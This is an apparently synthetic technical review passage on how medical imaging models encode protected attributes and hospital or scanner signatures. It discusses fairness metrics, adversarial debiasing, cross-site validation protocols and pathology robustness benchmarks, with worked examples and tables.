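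Developers cannot tell from images and labels alone which differences between groups are justified. A higher disease rate in one group looks the same in the data whether it comes from biology or from access to care. As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will be used, and asking whether the difference would still exist there. This makes the assumption explicit, but someone must still judge what an unbiased setting is. Unequal access to the dermatology clinic may well persist after the model is installed, but that would not make it fair. Jones and colleagues therefore expect that developers will often need a medical ethicist.

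The remedy also depends on why the groups differ. Resampling the data or preventing the model from using group features can correct an unjustified difference in disease rates. Neither corrects labels that are less accurate for one group, which may need relabelling. When the disease looks different across groups because of referral rules, Jones and colleagues knew of no general solution except collecting better data. They also knew of no image-analysis method that could handle justified and unjustified differences in the same dataset, although real datasets may well contain both.

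### Removing the attribute from the model

The simplest policy is to prevent a model from encoding protected attributes, so that neither the model nor an output layer added later can use them. A common method is adversarial training, in which a second classifier learns to predict the attribute from the main network's activations, while the main network learns to detect disease and make that classifier fail. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) applies this method to the representations of a CT foundation model.

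Petersen and colleagues reply that the policy can harm accuracy without guaranteeing fair treatment. If nobody can tell the groups apart from the activations, then the activations have the same distribution in every group, and so do the model's diagnoses. The model must therefore diagnose the disease equally often in each group, even if it is more common in one of them. For two groups with disease rates p₁ and p₂, the error rates e₁ and e₂ must satisfy

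e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger patients have a disease, and a model diagnoses the same share of each group, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least 20 percentage points. For example, if it diagnoses 20% of each group, it misses at least 10 ill patients per 100 older people and wrongly diagnoses at least 10 per 100 younger people.

A weaker requirement is that the activations have the same distribution in both groups among ill patients, and likewise among healthy patients. This allows different rates of diagnosis, but it conflicts with calibration, which means that about 30% of patients with a score of 30% have the disease. Suppose a given score is four times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones in both groups. With the disease rates above, that score corresponds to a 31% risk for younger patients and a 63% risk for older ones,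 so it cannot be calibrated for both groups.

Both requirements also ignore differences in severity. If patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease, the network can make the two distributions match only by giving the same activations to patients from different groups whose disease differs in severity. This treats the groups unequally, and people are unlikely to notice because it happens inside the network.

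Requiring that a patient's score stay the same if only their sex changed seems closer to what people mean by fairness. But it is unclear what an investigator should change in the image. A "male" version of a woman's chest radiograph might need a different torso, different organ sizes and a different presentation of the disease. Petersen and colleagues point out that the requirement also restricts how the model uses features that only correlate with sex, such as body-mass index. The counterfactual images described in the previous section therefore test reliance on whatever features the generator changes to alter a patient's "sex".

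Petersen and colleagues see a possible benefit in encoding group differences. A model that learns these differences from images could represent the relevant physical traits by degree instead of sorting patients into fixed categories, which might suit people of mixed race better. They admit that this is idealised. They object to strict invariance, but allow that reducing unnecessarily strong encoding might help. Removal may also be incomplete, since *ShortKit-ML* cites evidence that directions associated with bias can persist after projection.

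### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

The shortcut-testing study defines a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes performance less fair without considerably improving accuracy. Its method, ShorT, trains many versions of a model that encode the attribute to different degrees and checks whether those that encode more of it are less fair.

The team added a second output, which predicts age, to a model that detects effusion in NIH chest radiographs, and scaled that output's influence on the shared layers during training. A positive scale strengthens the encoding of age, while a negative one weakens it, as in adversarial training. The team trained five models at each of 25 scales, 125 in total, and fitted a linear probe for age to each. For the ordinary effusion model, the probe's average error was 11.9 years. Always guessing the mean age gave an average error of 13.6 years,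 and a network trained to predict age gave 6.4.

To measure unfairness, the team used logistic regression to estimate how the model's diagnoses change with age, separately for patients with and without the condition. The separation is the average absolute value of the two slopes, and zero means no steady change with age. The team plotted separation against the probe's error for all the models and calculated a rank correlation. They did the same for race in a model that detects an enlarged heart in CheXpert radiographs, and for age in a model that recognises acne. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with stronger encoding were less fair.

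| Condition and attribute | Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Original: patients with effusion 3 years older on average | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age | Biased: 11 years older | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, age | Balanced: ages about equal | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | CheXpert | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, age | Dermatology: patients with acne 19 years younger | 0.18 | 0.07 |

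The effusion results are the most convincing because the team controlled the link between age and disease by dropping some images from training. Weakening the encoding of age in the biased models roughly halved the separation, with only a slight loss of accuracy. Balancing the data worked better, producing fairer models than the original data did, with the same average AUC (0.88). For enlarged hearts, some models were fairer than the original and just as accurate, which suggests the original gained little from encoding race.

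The study also gives direct evidence that a probe cannot measure unfairness. Among effusion models whose probes predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0016 after training on balanced data and 0.0384 after training on biased data. Age was about equally readable in both groups, but performance varied far more with age in the biased models. The paper describes 0.0384 as a 47% difference in performance per decade of age. Because 0.0384 comes from logistic regression, the 47% is strictly a difference in odds. With that difference, if a model detected 80% of effusions at one age, it would detect about 85% or 73% in patients ten years older, depending on whether performance rises or falls with age.

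The acne model performed much worse for older patients, and the team concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. But its correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that the team counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. The two results fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 significance threshold, and training more models could move either across it. The team acknowledges that the test does not measure how large or harmful a shortcut is. Reducing the encoding of age may also remove other information from the shared layers, so a change in fairness may not be due to age alone.

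### Encoding and fairness at other hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examined the same relationship on a larger scale, with 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR across four findings, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race) and six training methods. The team measured fairness by comparing how often a model missed disease in different groups. For "no finding", this means comparing false-positive rates.

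When a probe could predict an attribute more accurately from a model, that model usually had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. The team concluded that the models use demographic shortcuts.

The correlations don't fully support that conclusion, especially for age. In the invented example at the start of this section, a model that uses age correctly gives the same sign a score of 63% in an older patient and 31% in a younger one. With a threshold of 50%, it detects the disease in the older patient and misses it in the younger one, so correct use of age produces a gap. The team's own results are consistent with this, because models with smaller gaps for "no finding" tended to be less equally calibrated across age groups (a correlation of −0.85). Using race would be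 harder to justify, but differences in age and disease rates can also contribute to racial gaps, as Glocker and colleagues found when they balanced their test sets.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether encoding predicts unfairness because they make different comparisons. Within one dataset, where an attribute has a fixed association with disease, models that encode the attribute more strongly may also rely on it more. Across datasets, the strength of that association matters more, which is why the balanced and biased effusion models had very different separations even though age was equally readable from both.

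Adversarial training and similar methods could close fairness gaps on new MIMIC-CXR images with little loss of AUC, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR were usually less fair elsewhere. In another three, fairness on MIMIC-CXR had only a weak positive relationship with fairness elsewhere. In a separate test, a model trained on CheXpert wrongly labeled sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate, but on MIMIC-CXR that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

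The team then asked how a developer with only local data should choose a model that will be fair elsewhere. They compared eight selection rules over 42 combinations of outside dataset, finding and attribute. On average, it worked better to choose the model from which a probe read the attribute least accurately than to choose the one with the smallest local gap. Among the training methods, an adversarial one that removes group information gave the smallest gaps at other hospitals.

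This is the best evidence for discouraging encoding, and it is a practical argument that holds even if some uses of an attribute are not faults. The evidence is weaker for race than for age or sex, because CheXpert was the only outside dataset that recorded race. The team accepts that a model should sometimes rely on an attribute to the extent that the attribute affects the disease, as sex does for breast cancer. They also warn that forcing error rates to match across groups can make performance worse for every group, an effect known as levelling down.

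Later work adds examples of unequal performance but does not settle what causes it. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) reports that models combining images and text can also underdiagnose marginalised groups. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, report that training on altered copies of images made race harder to detect and improved fairness. This fits the idea that encoding race contributes to the performance gaps, but altering the images may also have improved fairness in other ways.

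*An investigation into the causes of race bias* studied networks that outline the heart on MRI scans, a task in which race has no obvious role. Separate networks still recognised race with high accuracy after the team removed the heart from the images, and they responded most to regions such as the fat under the skin and image artefacts. A simple classifier could also predict race from the outlining network's activations. The team calls this encoding a likely cause of the network's unequal performance across races, although being able to predict race from the activations does not by itself show that the encoding causes the inequality.

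### Concept directions used to reduce racial disparity

A group including Correa and Banerjee has used concept directions to decide which part of a network to retrain. The underlying method, from *Two-step adversarial debiasing with partial learning* (Correa, Jeong and colleagues, 2021), adds a second output for race and alternates between two steps. In one, the network learns to predict both the diagnosis and race. In the other, the method reverses the training signal for race so that the shared layers lose that information. Retraining every layer can make the diagnosis less accurate, so the group retrains only some of them. In 2021 they chose these layers by removing parts of each layer and measuring how much the prediction of race worsened, not by using concept directions.

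They tested the method on 137,985 chest radiographs and 34,134 mammograms from Emory University. The mammogram task was to classify breast density. They measured disparity by dividing the share of true cases the model detected in one racial group by the share it detected in White patients, and counted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair.

| Task and group | Before | All layers retrained | Selected layers retrained |
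|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs), Black patients | 1.33 | Not stated | 1.11 |
| Low breast density, Asian patients | 3.37 | 1.89 | 1.67 |

Oedema was the only chest finding outside the fair range before the correction, and its AUC fell slightly afterwards, from 0.898 to 0.883. The mammogram ratios are harder to interpret. A ratio of 3.37 would mean that the model recognised at most 30% of White women's low-density breasts. Yet it recognised 86% and 77% of all cases in the two low-density classes, and nearly half the patients were White. The researchers may have inverted the ratio. The correction also lowered the share of the least dense breasts that the model recognised, from 86% to 68%.

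Breast density is an example of the problem Petersen and colleagues describe. It differs on average between racial groups, so activations that represent density accurately will also carry some information about race. A model cannot lose all of that information and still measure density well. Correa and colleagues blame this link for the drop in performance when they retrained every layer and for their failure to reduce the disparity for Asian women with denser breasts.

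The 2021 tests used only Emory images. *Efficient adversarial debiasing with concept activation vector* (2024) introduced concept directions to find the layers responsible for learning race, and tested the models at new sites. On outside chest radiographs, the average AUC was 0.57 for the original models, 0.81 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.87 after debiasing. On mammograms from a mainly Hispanic population, the average rose from 0.80 to 0.86. *Adversarial Debiasing techniques towards 'fair' skin lesion classification* (Correa-Medero, Patel and Banerjee, 2023) used adversarial training to reduce bias related to skin colour.

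The gains at new sites are large, but an average AUC can rise while the gap between racial groups stays the same or grows. An AUC of 0.57 is close to chance, so the original chest models may have depended on something specific to Emory, and retraining may have removed that dependence as well as the one on race. Retraining the same number of randomly chosen layers would show whether the concept direction made the difference, and reporting missed diagnoses by race at each site would show whether patients in the affected groups benefited.

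## Validating the evidence across sites, scanners and populations

Teams usually examine a medical imaging model using images from a few hospitals, but many other hospitals may later use the model. At a new hospital, any of three things may happen without the others: the model diagnoses less accurately, the concept direction stops separating images with the attribute from images without it, or the finding that the model relies on the attribute no longer holds.

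A direction for film markers may fail at a second hospital that puts them in a different corner, even though the model relies on markers at both. Conversely, a direction may separate the new hospital's images perfectly, but small steps along it may change nothing if the model's output has levelled off, as in the earlier drain example. A model can also stay accurate at a new hospital by using a shortcut that works there too, such as chest drains. External validation usually measures diagnostic accuracy at outside hospitals, so it should also include separate tests of the direction and of the model's reliance on the confounder.

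### A protocol for a new site

1. Match the images at every site on disease, age and the way staff acquired them.
2. Fit the direction at some of the sites and keep at least one site out.
3. Without refitting, compute the direction's AUC for the attribute at the held-out site.
4. Fit a new direction at the held-out site and compute its cosine with the old one. Compare this with the cosine between directions fitted to two halves of a single site.
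5. Repeat the sensitivity and intervention tests at the held-out site with both directions.
6. Resample patients and sites to estimate the uncertainty of each result.

The matching has to come first because the sites may be confounded in different ways. Suppose that being male adds the same unit vector **u** to the activations at two sites, and disease adds a perpendicular unit vector **v**. The disease is 50 percentage points more common in men at site A and 50 points more common in women at site B. The difference of means for "male" is then **u** + 0.5**v** at A and **u** − 0.5**v** at B. The cosine between these directions is 0.6, even though sex affects the activations identically at both sites. A model that responds only to disease would have a derivative of 0.45 along the first direction and −0.45 along the second, so being male would seem to raise its output at A and lower it at B.

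AUC at the held-out site is a better measure than the probe's accuracy. If a new scanner adds the same vector to every image's activations, nearly all the images may fall on one side of the probe's boundary, but their order along the direction stays the same. The attribute must vary within the held-out site, as sex, age and the use of portable equipment usually do. A direction that separates Mount Sinai images from NIH images cannot be tested in Indiana, because none of Indiana's images come from either hospital. To test such a direction elsewhere, an investigator has to replace the hospital label with a physical attribute that several hospitals share, such as the make of scanner.

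Directions fitted to different patients at the same hospital also differ, because each has sampling error. Let c_A and c_B be the cosines between directions fitted to random halves of the patients at sites A and B, and let c_AB be the cosine between the two sites' directions, fitted to samples of the same size as the halves. For a difference of means, sampling error lengthens a vector but does not, on average, change its dot product with an independent one. The ratio

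c_AB / √(c_A c_B)

therefore estimates the cosine that the two sites would show with unlimited data. If c_AB is 0.45 and both split-half cosines are 0.5, the ratio is 0.9, and most of the disagreement was noise. If the split-half cosines are 0.95, the ratio is only 0.47, and the two directions really do differ.

The sensitivity test needs both the old direction and the refitted one. In the last layer before a linear output, the derivative along a given vector is the same for every image, so the old direction would give the same result at any hospital. Only the refitted direction can show there that the attribute now affects the model's activations differently. In earlier layers, the derivative depends on the images, so the old direction is worth testing too.

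### Directions for one disease in two collections

In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) compared directions across two chest radiograph collections, NIH and CheXpert. They fitted linear classifiers to the activations of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and reconstruct it. They trained each classifier on 250 images with a disease label and 250 without it. The table gives the cosines they report for atelectasis.

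| Directions compared | Single fits | Averages of several fits |
|---|---|---|
| Both from NIH | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Both from CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| One from each | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| One from NIH, one random | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Maksudov and colleagues conclude that the concepts are stable across datasets, since 0.41 is far above the value for random vectors. That comparison shows only that the two directions have something in common. The comparison with 0.97 is more informative about stability, and it suggests that the concepts are not stable. The ratio above is 0.42, which corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees. The true ratio may be somewhat higher, because the paper does not describe splitting the patients into separate halves, and averages that share images agree too closely.

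With an angle that large between the two directions, the result of a sensitivity test on one barely constrains the result on the other. If a model's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the NIH direction, its cosine with the CheXpert direction could be anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.99. The two directions also changed images differently. When the team moved images along the averaged direction for an enlarged heart, the overlap between the changed pixels and the marked region was 0.36 for the NIH direction and 0.22 for the CheXpert direction, where 1 is perfect overlap.

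The study does not explain the difference. The two collections have different patients and labelling methods, and either could account for some of the angle. The study's concepts were diseases rather than hospitals or scanners, and its autoencoder makes no diagnosis, so the experiment could not test whether a finding of reliance in one collection holds in the other.

A training method called DISC treats concepts that are unstable across environments as spurious. If the environments are hospitals, this will catch a shortcut that works in only some of them. It can miss one that works in all of them, as a chest drain might. It could also discard a valid sign of disease whose importance varies because one hospital's patients are more severely ill. Instability is a good reason to investigate why a concept varies, but it doesn't prove that the concept is spurious.

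### Patients, slides and the number of sites

Images from the same patient resemble each other, and a probe can rely on this resemblance even when all the images come from one hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven pathology models on nine prostate tissue slides, each from a different patient at the same hospital. A classifier given a model's activations for a small patch of tissue could identify the patch's slide with 81–90% accuracy, against 11% by chance. Classifiers trained to recognise the growth pattern that pathologists use to grade prostate cancer were correct on 72–80% of patches when they had trained on other patches from the same slide, and on 47–60% when the slide was new.

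Resampling should therefore draw whole patients, with all their images. If the conclusion is meant to cover hospitals in general, it should draw whole hospitals too. Suppose we measure a model's average derivative at J sites with n patients each. If the true value varies between sites with standard deviation σ_S, and between patients within a site with standard deviation σ_P, the variance of the overall average is

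σ_S²/J + σ_P²/(Jn).

Adding patients shrinks only the second term. With σ_S = 0.2 and σ_P = 1, five sites with 200 patients each give a standard error of 0.095. Increasing the number of patients tenfold at the same five sites reduces it only to 0.090, while spreading the original 1,000 patients evenly across 20 sites reduces it to 0.055.

The number of sites also limits significance tests. Suppose three hospitals use one make of scanner, three use another, and a model's scores differ between the two groups. There are only 20 ways to assign the two makes to six hospitals with three each, so a two-sided test that shuffles the makes cannot give a p-value below 0.1, even with a million images. Resampling sites is also unreliable when there are only a handful, and reporting each site's result separately is then more honest.

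### One scanner and one patient group per site

More images cannot help at all if every site has one scanner and one kind of patient. Suppose site A images only healthy people, site B images only ill people, and each has its own scanner. A model's output equals a single activation, which is 0 for every image from A and 1 for every image from B. The scanner or the disease could be responsible:

| Image | Activation if the scanner is responsible | Activation if the disease is responsible |
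|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient, scanner A | 0 | 0 |
| Ill patient, scanner B | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy patient, scanner B | 1 | 0 |
| Ill patient, scanner A | 0 | 1 |

In these data, every patient at one site has the disease and every patient at the other does not, so a scanner detector and a disease detector would give the same results. Probes, derivatives, cosines and projections are all computed from these images, so none of them can distinguish the two detectors. Matching patients across sites by disease status is impossible because no two patients from different sites have the same status.

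With a little overlap, the effects of site and disease can in principle be separated, but doing so takes much more data. If 98% of the images from one site show the disease and only 2% of those from an equally large site do, the correlation between site and disease is 0.96. In a linear regression on both, the variance of the estimated site effect is then 1/(1 − 0.96²), or about 13 times what it would be if site and disease were unrelated.

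Public collections can have this structure without it being obvious. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) holds slides from more than 140 institutions, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that each of its site codes stands for one institution and one cancer type. Using the codes as site labels therefore completely confounds site with cancer type. In other collections, only some of the factors coincide. The slides in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) came from two Spanish hospitals that both supplied all six tumour types, so an investigator can separate hospital from tumour type. However, each hospital had its own scanner, so a "scanner" direction fitted to these slides could equally be a "hospital" direction.

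Scanning the same tissue or person on both scanners fills in the missing rows of the table. If a healthy patient from site A gives 0 on scanner A and 1 on scanner B, the scanner is responsible, whereas if both scans give 0, the scanner is not responsible. Over many pairs, the average difference in activations also gives a scanner direction that disease cannot confound, and the average difference in output directly measures the model's reliance on the scanner.

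Pathologists can vary the stain as well as the scanner. PLISM, a public dataset, contains slides of 46 types of human tissue, stained with 13 protocols and scanned on seven scanners. For a given stain, all seven scans show the same physical section. Slides with different stains come from adjacent sections, which contain nearly the same tissue but different cells. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* also controlled both factors, using soft tissue tumours, and found several foundation models encouragingly robust, especially when training included a few slides with varied stains. Researchers who cannot restain tissue can simulate the variation instead. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) does this by shifting images towards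 measured staining conditions, so that a change in performance has a known cause.

Because MRI uses no ionising radiation, researchers can scan the same volunteers on several machines. If the volunteers are all healthy, though, researchers cannot use the paired scans to detect a scanner effect that appears only in diseased tissue. Repeat scans also isolate only the effects of what changes between them. Scanning a slide twice does not reveal the effects of how the hospital fixed or cut the tissue, or of which patients it treats.

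### How strongly pathology models encode the hospital

Pathology foundation models are the best-studied example of models whose representations contain traces of the site that produced the image. A laboratory cuts tissue into thin sections, stains them and scans the slides, and each step varies between hospitals. The models process a slide in small square patches.

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found that the activations of histopathology foundation models contain hospital signatures. These signatures dominated the distances between images, remained after stain normalisation (adjusting the colours to a common standard) and appeared in several principal components. When there are many hospitals, a single "hospital" direction is unlikely to capture all the differences between them, because the average activations of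 five hospitals, for example, can differ along up to four independent directions. The presence of a signature in several principal components doesn't by itself show that it has more than one direction, since a single direction can be spread across several components.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) uses 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five TCGA centres. Each centre had supplied several cancer types, which avoids the perfect overlap between site codes and cancer types. Logistic regression on the activations of ten public foundation models identified the centre with 93–99% accuracy. Accuracy was 69% for an eleventh network, which was not a foundation model and had been trained on a small set of a single tissue. The centre was easier to predict than the cancer type. For Phikon-v2, accuracy was 99.3%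 for the centre and 83% for the cancer type.

To test whether this affected diagnoses, the team used a classifier that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours in activation space. When the classifier was wrong, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. They did this for breast and colon cancer. All five centres had supplied slides of both, so a model insensitive to the centre would draw one misleading neighbour in five from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the patch's own centre, and all the other models also exceeded one in five.

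This is evidence of reliance and not only of encoding, because the neighbour method's output depends directly on which patches are close. It is weaker evidence about other classifiers, such as logistic regression, which could ignore the directions that encode the centre. De Jong and colleagues therefore checked whether logistic regression failed on the same patches. It was more likely to misclassify patches that the neighbour method often misclassified because of the centre. Some of that agreement may arise because certain patches are hard for any classifier.

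### The robustness index

De Jong and colleagues summarised each model with a robustness index. For every patch they took the 50 nearest neighbours and computed

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

adding up both counts over all patches before dividing. Virchow2 scored 1.2, and the other nine foundation models scored below 1, with Phikon-v2 at 0.74.

A neighbour of the same type from the same centre counts on both sides of this fraction and pulls it towards 1. Later work therefore uses only the neighbours for which cancer type and centre point to different answers. If SO is the number of neighbours with the same class but another centre, and OS the number with another class but the same centre, the newer index is

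RI = SO / (SO + OS).

The new index ranges from 0 to 1, and an old index of 1 corresponds to a new index of 0.5. Suppose that of 50 neighbours, 30 match on both class and centre, 5 match only on class, 10 match only on centre and 5 match on neither. The old index divides the 35 that match on class by the 40 that match on centre, giving 0.88, which looks close to balanced. The new index divides the 5 that match only on class by the 15 that match on exactly one of the two, giving 0.33.

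The same value can have different meanings on different datasets. In a balanced set with K classes and C centres, activations that carried no information at all would on average give

RI = (C − 1) / ((C − 1) + (K − 1)).

That is 0.5 for four classes and four centres but 0.8 for two classes and five centres. A high index is therefore evidence of useful activations only if the classes can also be predicted from them.

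The newer index is the central measure of PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. Its data cover 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), who used PathoROB in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. The benchmark also measures how much performance drops in downstream tasks and whether activations cluster by centre. All 20 models tested had robustness deficits, and a low index was associated with poorer generalisation and potentially dangerous diagnostic errors. Correcting the images' colours, or adjusting the activations afterwards, reduced the risk of such errors but did not remove it. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, index scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score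 higher.

### A margin for every patch

In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) found that the index is often computed from a minority of the data. On PathoROB's lymph-node images from Camelyon, the benchmark checks 11 neighbours per patch. Most of these match the patch on both class and centre, so they do not count. Depending on the model, only 10–46% of patches had at least one neighbour that counted, so the index compared different models on different patches.

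Their alternative searches outward from each patch until it has found the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind. If d_SO is the average distance to those with the same class and another centre, and d_OS the average distance to those with another class and the same centre, the margin is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

The score is positive when patches with the same biology are closer together than patches from the same centre, and negative when they are farther apart. If the same-biology distance is 0.2 and the same-centre distance is 0.3, the score is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. The table shows some of the Camelyon results. The last row is a control, a network trained on everyday photographs.

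| Model | Accuracy for the centre | Robustness index | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 95.4% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 92.7% | 0.84 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI | 99.9% | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.9% | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 100.0% | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 91.2% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

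The control had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, and the hospital was slightly harder to identify from the control than from any pathology model. Training on pathology slides made both the disease and the hospital easier to identify, and in about half the models the increase was larger for the hospital.

The margin adds little for ranking models, since its ranking correlated at 0.95 with the index and at −0.94 with the accuracy of a simple probe for the centre. Its advantage is that it gives every patch a value. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, but CONCH has nearly twice as many patches for which the centre outweighs the biology. In every model, the tenth of patches with the lowest margins had a negative average. An investigator could check whether these patches come mainly from one hospital, tumour type or patient group, although Grisi and colleagues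 have not yet demonstrated this.

The study tested whether the margin predicts reliance on shortcuts. Linear classifiers were trained on each model's activations while the association between centre and disease in the training data was increased from none to perfect. Performance fell less for models with higher median margins. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on the three benchmarks when the test images came from the training centres, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from other centres or cohorts.

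### Fine-tuning the hospital away

Two teams have since fine-tuned existing models to respond less to scanner and stain. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* describes SPECTRA, which trains on PLISM's matched images. The network receives a patch from one combination of scanner and stain and 900 patches from another combination, one of which shows the same tissue location. It learns to produce similar activations for the two matching patches. Because all 900 share one scanner and one stain, recognising the scanner does not help to find the match.

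Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten models and raised the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. The table compares the two teams' results on the five models both tested, averaged over three PathoROB datasets.

| Model | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 → 0.81 | 0.47 → 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 → 0.91 | 0.76 → 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.91 |
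| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.80 → 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.86 → 0.91 |

Most models also got better at predicting gene activity and classifying slides, so the improvement did not come from erasing information indiscriminately. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's activations for the Camelyon images grouped by hospital and not at all by cancer. Activations from the three hospitals that used the same scanner formed a single cluster, while those from the two hospitals with different scanners were separate, which suggests that the scanner was a large part of the hospital's signature. After fine-tuning, the hospitals mixed and the patches grouped by cancer. None of these five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning, so the effect carried over to new sites.

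The Waiv preprint does not describe its training data or objective, so nobody else can repeat the procedure. SPECTRA describes both, but it used the PathoROB index to decide when to stop training. Its scores on that index are therefore somewhat inflated, although this could hardly explain an increase as large as Phikon-v2's. Fine-tuning also worsened calibration for several of SPECTRA's models.

### A better index and a new hospital

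The index measures which patches are close together, but a diagnosis depends on the output layer that a developer trains on top. Suppose disease shifts the activations by 10 units along one axis (a₁) and the hospital shifts them by 1 unit along a perpendicular axis (a₂). Patches with the same disease status are then always closer together than patches from the same hospital with different status, so the index is 1. An output layer that computes a₁/10 + a₂ would still depend on the hospital as much as on the disease, and a training set in which the two coincide could produce such a layer. Even for Virchow2, which had the highest margin on Camelyon, a simple classifier could identify the centre for 96% of patches.

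A strong trace of the source in a model's activations does not necessarily make diagnoses less accurate. In the prostate experiment, the slide was easier to identify from HistoEncoder's activations (90%) than from those of the other six models, yet classifiers built on HistoEncoder were the most accurate on new slides (60%). Virchow2, which had the highest index in the 2025 comparison, tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides (47%). This ranking could easily change because the experiment used only nine slides, but it shows why an index cannot replace a test of the diagnosis itself.

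The benchmarks also cover only labelled differences. A new hospital may fix its tissue differently or treat patients with rarer tumours, and these differences may not resemble those between the hospitals in PathoROB. The SPECTRA paper cites a study of identical slides on different scanners in which the AUC hardly changed but calibration shifted. A fixed threshold could then send more or fewer patients for treatment, even though the model ranked them as well as before. Grisi and colleagues state that their margin does not replace external validation. A hospital still needs to test the finished diagnostic system on its own patients before using it, and ideally to rescan some slides from a hospital where the system already works.

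### Brain imaging, regulators and reporting guidelines

Brain imaging has much less evidence of this kind. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, reviewed about 409 studies from 2017 to 2025 that applied explanation methods to brain images and found none that used concept-based explanations. Their search terms did not include concept activation vectors, and related work such as DeepRepViz exists. The survey still suggests that researchers in the field have rarely tried the approach, let alone repeated it at a second site.

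Regulators and journals concentrate on data and performance. The American, Canadian and British regulators' joint principles of good machine learning practice (2021) call for data that represent the intended patients and test data that are independent of the training data in patient, acquisition and site. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, calls for reporting performance in key subgroups. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging first published in 2020, includes testing on external data. It also comes closest to covering evidence from inside the model, with an item on explanation methods such as heatmaps and how the authors validated them. None of the three requires a probe, a concept direction or a test of whether the diagnosis depends on the hospital.
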